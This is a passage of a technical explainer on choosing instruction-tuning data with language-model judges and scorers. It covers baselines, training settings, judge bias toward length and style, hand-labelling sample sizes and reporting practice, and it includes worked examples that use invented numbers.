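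Si and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on Alpaca-GPT4, and each selected set contains 5% of that dataset. FactScore is the percentage of facts that are correct in the biographies the trained model writes, and MT-Bench scores here are out of 100.

| Training data | FactScore | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 41.9 | 64.3 |
| Highest IFD | 46.7 | 65.0 |
| NOVA | 50.5 | 64.6 |
| NOVA, familiarity only | 55.6 | 48.6 |
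| NOVA, quality only | 43.7 | 65.2 |

The last two rows show that accuracy and judged quality can differ widely. Selecting by familiarity alone produced the most accurate student, but its MT-Bench score was by far the lowest. The student with the highest MT-Bench score, trained on data selected by quality alone, was barely more accurate than one trained on all the data.

The comparison has no random baseline, so some of NOVA's gain over the full pool may come from training on less data. The IFD student also became more accurate, although IFD favors answers that are hard for a model to predict. NOVA's 3.8-point lead over IFD is a fairer measure of what the familiarity filter adds, but it may still overstate the filter's effect because the NOVA student stated fewer facts per biography (33.8 against 39.2).

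A familiar answer can be wrong. If a pretrained model consistently answers "Dar es Salaam" when asked for the capital of Tanzania, NOVA will treat that answer as familiar and the correct answer, "Dodoma", as unfamiliar, so a researcher still has to check the facts.

### Checks for each type of task

The best way to check code is to run it against tests, as Olmo 3's developers did. Language models seem to be worse at reading code for errors than at writing it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88.1% of JudgeBench's coding problems but picked the right program in only 64.3% of pairs. A researcher should also run the tests on a few deliberately broken programs to check that the tests catch the errors.

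For math and multiple-choice questions, a program can compare the final answer with a key. This check commonly fails when a right answer is in an unexpected format. Tan and colleagues guarded against this by having GPT-4o-mini also extract and check the final answer, then dropping every case where the two disagreed. A matching final answer doesn't guarantee valid reasoning, so it is worth reading some of the solutions that pass.

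For factual questions, the judge needs a verified reference answer. Having a model draft the references and people check them takes less time than writing them from scratch, which took the experts in Krumdick and colleagues' study about an hour per question. Requests for stories or advice have no single right answer, but a person can still check any factual claims in the responses.

Even a judge that grades only correctness can bring in a preference for detail. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) had a language-model judge grade GPT-4o's answers to legal questions, then compared its grades with those of people who had the official answers:

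| | People: right | People: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: right | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: wrong | 10.8% | 27.1% |

Keeping only the answers that the judge accepted would reduce the error rate from 28% to 1.4%. But the judge also rejected 15% of the right answers, and the paper notes that the judge could reject an answer for being underspecified even when its facts were consistent. The filter would therefore probably remove some good short answers too.

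Judges with similar overall agreement can differ in how strict they are. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), agreement with legal experts was κ = 0.726 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.715 for GPT-5.4. Gemini wrongly rejected more than three times as many items as it wrongly accepted, while GPT-5.4's ratio was 1.3. A researcher with a large pool can use a strict judge, provided that the correct answers it rejects aren't mostly short ones.

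### How many answers to label by hand

To report error rates before and after selection, a researcher can draw one random sample from the pool and another from the kept set, mix them, and have people mark each answer without knowing which set it came from. The number needed from each set is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the expected error rates. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. For the invented pool, with rates of 20% and 13%, n is about 437 from each set. If selection lowered the error rate only to 17%, n would be about 2,600, more than the kept set contains.

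A simple random sample of 437 kept answers would include only about 109 short ones, and about five of those would be wrong, too few to compare error rates by length. Sampling long and short answers separately is better. The overall error rate is then the average of the two groups' rates, weighted by their shares of the kept set: 0.75 × 15.8% + 0.25 × 4.8% = 13%.

A judge can stretch the hand labels further. If it accepts a share a of all answers, t of the right ones and f of the wrong ones, then

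share that is right = (a − f) / (t − f)

In *Beyond Case Law*, the grader accepted 85% of right answers (t = 0.85) and 3.2% of wrong ones (f = 0.032). If the same grader accepted 70% of a new sample, about 82% of the answers in that sample would be right. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes both rates in its estimates and allows them to differ between groups of answers. This matters after selection, because a judge that accepts too many long wrong answers will have a higher f on the kept set than on the pool. The judge that made the selection can't be used for this check, because it has already accepted everything in the kept set.

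*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number of hand labels needed by more than half. If one model wrote the pool and the judge is no more accurate than that model, the 437 labels per set could fall to about 219 at best.

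## Testing the selected data by training on it

Counting the tokens, hedges and errors in a selected set describes what the judge kept. To find out whether the set makes a better student model, a researcher has to train one on it and compare it with other students. The result depends heavily on which students the researcher compares, how the researcher trained them and who grades them.

### Five students

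A fair test trains students on five sets:

- the selected examples
- the same number of random examples, to show whether the scores did anything
- random examples with the same total of answer tokens, to show whether the selected set won only because it held more text to learn from
- the same number of examples with the longest answers, to show whether sorting by length would have worked as well
- the full pool, to show whether discarding data was a good idea at all

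Matching the random baseline to the selected data by total tokens can require many more examples. If 1,000 selected answers average 300 tokens and the pool's answers average 100, the token-matched baseline needs 3,000 examples. That gives it the advantage of covering three times as many instructions. A convincing selection should therefore beat both this baseline and a random sample of 1,000 examples.

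A researcher can also compare the selected data with random instructions matched to it across the whole distribution of lengths. *MADS*, the neuron-counting method, reports an average improvement of 5.10%. Random instructions with the same lengths gave 2.28%, so length could explain less than half of the gain.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) shows that a comparison without a random baseline can mislead. Earlier results had suggested that smaller training sets were better, but the subsets came from different versions of the data. The researchers then tested this directly on one pool of 62,562 reasoning examples. They predicted that the 15,607 examples with the best-structured reasoning would beat a random 15,607 by more than two points. The model trained on the selected set scored 69.5, compared with 69.0 for the random set and 69.5 for the full pool.

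Comparing the selected data with one random set isn't enough either. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* drew five random sets of 10,000 from the same million examples, and the Qwen2-7B models trained on them had average scores ranging from 57.0 to 59.3. A selection method that only matched the best of these sets would appear to beat random selection by more than two points if the researcher compared it with the worst.

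Selection by score can also vary by chance, because judges produce ties and trained scorers depend on their random seeds. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) found that changing the quality classifier's seed affected results more than changing the language model's training seed. That study was about pretraining text, but each repeat of an instruction-tuning experiment should likewise include a new selection as well as a new training run. Testing adds noise too. In *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), evaluating the same run on a different machine changed its score by up to 2.3 points.

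### Training settings can reverse the result

Training a student model requires choosing a learning rate (how far each update moves the model), a batch size (how many examples go into each update) and a number of passes over the data. *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data* (Moon, Seo and Lim, 2025) surveys ten studies that trained Llama-2-7B on about 1,000 general examples. Their learning rates ranged from 0.00001 to 0.00005, their batch sizes from 8 to 128 and their passes from 3 to 15, often with no reason given.

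To test whether these choices matter, Moon and colleagues repeated the comparison between LIMA and the 1,000 longest Alpaca answers. They trained Llama-2-7B on each dataset under 16 settings, combining two learning rates, two learning-rate schedules, two batch sizes and two numbers of passes through the data. GPT-4o then compared the trained models on three sets of instructions. Five settings favored the longest Alpaca answers and two favored LIMA, so a researcher who picked one setting arbitrarily could have published either result.

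Training settings can matter more than the choice of data. When two students were trained on LIMA under different settings, one beat the other on 146 of 180 prompts, lost on 27 and tied on 7. That is a winning score of 1.66, while the highest score against random selection in Shen's comparisons was 1.46.

Using the same settings for every student favors whichever dataset those settings happen to suit. With Mistral-7B, one change of settings barely helped the LIMA student, which beat its earlier version 92 to 81. The same change did much more for the longest-answers student, which beat its earlier version 129 to 45.

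Moon and colleagues recommend comparing datasets at the best settings found for each. When they did this, the longest answers arguably came out ahead, as Zhao and colleagues had reported. For Llama-2-7B, the best settings included 15 passes over the data, while seven of the ten surveyed studies had used three. GPT-4o was the only judge. They also report no repeat runs with new seeds, so chance may explain some of the reversals, though it can't plausibly explain a split of 146 to 27.

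Tuning each student separately leads to different learning rates. In *Is it RL or Data?*, the best learning rate for a curated set of prompts differed by a factor of five from the best one for the uncurated mixture. *Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026) saves compute by choosing learning rates on random subsets and using them for every selection method. This probably gives the random baseline a slight advantage, which makes beating it more convincing.

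Tuning also creates a new way to win by luck. Suppose 16 settings are equally good, and chance varies their scores with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 16 will score about 1.8 points above their average. The researcher should therefore try the same number of settings for each student, choose among them on separate validation prompts, and retrain with new seeds for the final comparison.

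### Selecting from a million examples or more

Many selection methods were shown to work on pools the size of Alpaca, but developers often choose from millions of examples. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* tested six methods on OpenHermes 2.5, which has about a million examples, and on 440,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats with ChatGPT. The methods included IFD, two based on diversity, and one based on gradients, which measure how an example would change the model. Each method selected 10,000 examples. The table gives averages over tests of reasoning, math, code, knowledge and instruction-following, none of which used a judge.

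| Training data | Qwen2-7B, OpenHermes | Qwen2-7B, WildChat | Llama-3-8B, OpenHermes | Llama-3-8B, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, five draws | 57.0–59.3 | 58.5–59.6 | 51.6–54.0 | 52.8–54.4 |
| IFD | 55.1 | 57.4 | 48.7 | 53.1 |
| Best of the six methods | 59.6 | 60.5 | 53.5 | 54.6 |
| Selected by length within topics | 58.2 | 58.6 | 56.2 | 55.5 |
| Full pool | 59.7 | 61.7 | 57.2 | 54.6 |

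None of the six methods ever beat the best random draw by a full point. The paper also reports that no method was significantly better than random selection, but its statistical test appears to pool scores from very different benchmarks, which would hide a modest gain. The overlap between the averages is better evidence than that test.

The paper's subtitle, "Random Selection is Almost All You Need", is too broad because the researchers did not test judge-based methods such as AlpaGasus and Deita, citing the cost of grading so many examples. Student models trained on the full pool also outperformed those trained on any random draw of 10,000 examples.

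Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, used a pool of 5.8 million examples, made up of all the data considered for the open model Tülu 2. Their best method, RDS+, looks for examples that resemble the tasks the student will face. It works in four steps:

1. Collect tens to hundreds of sample questions and answers from the target tasks.
2. Run each sample and each pool example through the pretrained model, and average the model's last internal layer over the tokens, weighted by position.
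3. Compute the cosine similarity between every sample and every pool example.
4. Take the closest unused example for each sample in turn, and repeat until the set is full.

The researchers trained Llama-2-7B and averaged its scores on seven tests. In the first two columns, methods that use target samples chose a separate training set for each test. In the last two columns, each method chose one set for all seven.

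| Method | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million | AlpacaEval score for the 326,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced by source | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 | 43.2 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 | 5.6 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 | 57.4 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 45.6 |

A larger pool should help a good method, since it contains more good examples. Increasing the pool from 200,000 to 5.8 million examples helped RDS+ but hurt IFD and perplexity. Keeping 10,000 examples is a much stricter cut with the larger pool, and it raises the selection intensity in the breeder's calculation from about 2.1 to 3.2. If a higher score always meant a better example, the students trained on the IFD and perplexity selections would have improved. Their decline suggests that the very highest scores go to odd or unhelpful examples, which are more numerous in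 a larger pool.

RDS+ starts with samples of the target tasks, which IFD and random selection don't use. Its lead is therefore evidence for choosing relevant data, but little evidence about grading quality. Its results also depend heavily on which samples it starts with. When Ivison and colleagues selected 939,000 examples from the newer Tülu 3 pool, RDS+ averaged 76.1 and balanced random selection averaged 74.7. With samples from Arena-Hard, the RDS+ average fell to 67.3, although its AlpacaEval score was the highest in the comparison.

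Random selection also makes better use of compute when the selected set is small. RDS+ runs a model over millions of examples, which takes so much computation that it became more compute-efficient than random selection only when the selected set had about 326,000 examples or more.

### Why other studies find a gain

Several 2026 studies found that selection helped. In Gondara and colleagues' study, student models trained on judge-selected data had higher win rates than the random baseline when larger fractions of the data were kept. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Llama-2-7B-Chat consistently did better when trained on data filtered by DeepSeek-V3 than on random data. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports that strict filtering cut a pool of about 2.1 million examples to 1.1 million and raised the average over six tests from 67.8 to 68.8. This comparison has no random baseline, but one would not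 ordinarily expect cutting the data nearly in half to raise scores.

These results differ from the large-scale ones partly because the studies used different measures. Gondara and colleagues measured judges' preferences, while *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* used tests without a judge. Selection can make judges prefer a model's answers without improving its test scores. Different measures don't fully explain the results, though, because selection using Pang and colleagues' corrected judge ratings also beat random selection on tests with answer keys.

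The judge's task also differs. Gondara and colleagues first had the judge choose among answers to the same instruction, which is easier than ranking a poem against a program. *Poolwise* (2026) used reward models to measure part of this difficulty. It split 356 prompts in half by length. People rated the answers in the two halves about equally helpful, but all 17 released reward models gave lower average scores to answers to the longer prompts, by up to 0.39 standard deviations. This error would affect a ranking across the whole pool but would cancel out in a choice among answers to one prompt.

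Pools differ in how much bad data they contain. UltraFeedback deliberately includes answers from weak models, so a judge can improve the set just by avoiding them. OpenHermes has fewer obviously poor answers to remove. The large pools also combine many sources, and selecting by a single score can fill the set with one kind of task. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* found that selecting within topic clusters raised the entropy method's average by 3.2 points with Qwen2 and 4.9 with Llama-3. This supports the explanation that selecting by a single score leaves too little variety.

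Results also depend on the student model. In the same study, selecting by length within topics beat every random draw with Llama-3-8B but gave ordinary results with Qwen2-7B. The researchers suggest that weaker pretrained models benefit more from long examples.

Finally, a few bad examples probably do more harm in a set of 400 than in one of 326,000. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that performance rose, fell and rose again as the training set grew, and attributes the last rise to the quantity of data. Small sets can still be enough for some purposes. Gondara and colleagues' student models trained on 400 randomly chosen answers came within two points of the win rate of those trained on all 15,406.

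### When the selecting judge's relatives grade the student

If one judge selects the data and a related judge grades the student, a taste they share counts as improvement. Write Δq for the student's gain in quality, Δs for its gain in some style trait, and w for the weight a grader gives that trait. Then, roughly,

measured gain = Δq + w · Δs

Suppose, with invented numbers, that selection raises quality by 1 point and the style trait by 5. A related judge that weights the style trait at w = 0.8 measures a gain of 5 points, an unrelated judge with w = 0.2 measures 2, and a test with an answer key, where w is close to zero, measures 1. The related judge is the worst grader because it favors the same traits that selection raises.

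A similar error can occur when no judge selected the data. In Ivison and colleagues' comparison, the student trained on 326,000 examples selected by IFD scored 14 points above the random baseline on AlpacaEval, and a researcher who ran only that test would have chosen IFD over RDS+. But the IFD student had the lowest overall average. On SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage, it scored 17.0, while the student trained on random data scored 87.9. Some of that gap may come from wordy answers where the test expects a short phrase, but the IFD student also scored almost six points lower on MMLU, which is multiple-choice.

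Selection papers from 2026 still rely heavily on graders of this kind. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, train five small add-ons to GPT-2 for two passes over the data. They measure how strongly each example pushes the model to change, as the average size of its gradient, G₁ in the first pass and G₂ in the second. Leaving out small constants, an example's score is

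(G₁ − G₂) / G₁ × 1 / V₂

where V₂ is the variance among the five add-ons in the second pass. The score is high when the push shrinks as training proceeds and the add-ons agree about it.

The method selects data without a judge, but its main results are comparisons graded by GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B, using a prompt that lists level of detail among the criteria. The paper reports that the method matched or beat random selection and *Superfiltering* in 19 of 24 cases. It includes no tests with answer keys, and it uses the same learning rate for every selection method on a given base model.

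Yuan and colleagues also had people compare students trained on the selected 10% with students trained on the full pool. Students trained on the selected data won 44, tied 19 and lost 37 on Alpaca, and won 49, tied 8 and lost 43 on Alpaca-GPT4. If the students were equally good, splits at least this uneven would occur about half the time on Alpaca and 60% of the time on Alpaca-GPT4. The results are consistent with the claim that a tenth of the data is enough, but they are weak evidence that training on the selected data produces better students.

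Han and Huang's winning scores come from GPT-4.1-mini, which judged each pair in both orders. Using both orders protects against position bias but not against a preference for a style. *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026) used Qwen3 models as the data writers, judges and student, and acknowledges that the method needs testing on other model families.

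*MetaCurate* (2026) avoids the problem. It uses GPT-5.6 Luna to score records of a coding agent's work, but evaluates the students on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Tests check whether each repair works, so a student can't pass by writing in a style that Luna scores highly.

### A minimum defense

When a task has no such test, researchers need several imperfect ones. Using a judge from an unrelated model family removes much of the preference leakage, though judges from different families can share a preference for headings or detail. Length-adjusted win rates reduce the advantage of wordy answers but can overcorrect, so it helps to report the raw rates and the students' average answer lengths too. Researchers can also use prompts to bring the students' answer lengths closer together, as Zhao and colleagues did.

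Human raters are the best check on whether people like the answers, but evaluators still need to look at length. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), people preferred student models trained on curated data, whose answers averaged about 340 words, to a baseline that averaged 152. Longer answers were more likely to win. The extra length may have carried useful content, as the paper suggests, but the comparison can't separate the effect of content from the effect of length.

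Of these checks, only tests with known answers can show whether the student became more correct. The tests should cover the subjects the student will handle, and researchers should report the score on each test separately. In *ZGCM-1*, moving from broad to strict filtering raised the overall average but lowered the MATH-500 score from 77.6 to 75.4.

### What to report

A reader can judge a claim about selected data if the report includes:

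- the judge's exact prompt, grading scale and decoding rule, with the share of replies that software could read, as Gondara and colleagues recommend
- the probability that two examples receive the same grade, and for comparisons, how the researcher balanced the order of the answers
- the pool's sources, the keep fraction, and the number of examples and answer tokens behind each student
- how the selected set differs from the pool in length, tone, writers and error rate
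- results for all five students, with the number of selections and training runs and the spread between them
- the settings tried for each student and the validation data used to choose among them
- the family of each grader, the selecting judge and the models that wrote the answers
- raw and length-adjusted win rates, human wins, ties and losses, and the score on every answer-key test

### A worked decision

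Suppose a judge selects 5,000 examples from a pool of 50,000. The selected answers average 270 tokens and those in the whole pool average 150, so the token-matched baseline needs 9,000 examples. The researcher tunes each student separately and averages its results over three repeats. Each student's win rate is against one fixed set of reference answers. Differences below about 3 points in win rate or 1.5 points in accuracy could easily be chance. All the results are invented.

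| Student | Answer tokens | Win rate, related judge | Length-adjusted win rate, unrelated judge | Accuracy on answer-key tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected 5,000 | 1.35 million | 58% | 53% | 61.0% |
| Random 5,000 | 0.75 million | 46% | 46% | 59.2% |
| Random 9,000 | 1.35 million | 48% | 48% | 60.8% |
| Longest 5,000 | 2.5 million | 55% | 49% | 60.1% |
| Full pool | 7.5 million | 50% | 51% | 63.0% |

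Training on the selected set beats training on the same number of random examples by 12 points when the related judge scores the results. The lead is 5 points when an unrelated judge scores them, the scores are adjusted for length, and both sets have the same number of answer tokens. On that measure, the selected set also beats the longest answers by 4 points, so the scores used for selection reflected more than length.

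The selected student is 1.8 points more accurate than the count-matched random student but only 0.2 points more accurate than the token-matched one. The 1.8-point gain probably came mostly from training on more text, which random selection could have supplied without any grading.

People then compare the selected student with the token-matched random student on 200 new prompts, without knowing which is which. The selected student wins 90, ties 50 and loses 60. If the two students were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than one time in fifty, so the preference is probably real.

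For an assistant that mostly drafts emails and gives advice, the researcher should use the selected 5,000 examples. People prefer the student trained on them to one trained on the same amount of randomly selected text, and the selected examples contain less than a fifth of the full pool's answer tokens. The full pool is the better choice for an assistant that mostly answers factual questions, because the student trained on it is two points more accurate than the one trained on the selection, and the unrelated judge finds no clear difference between these two students.
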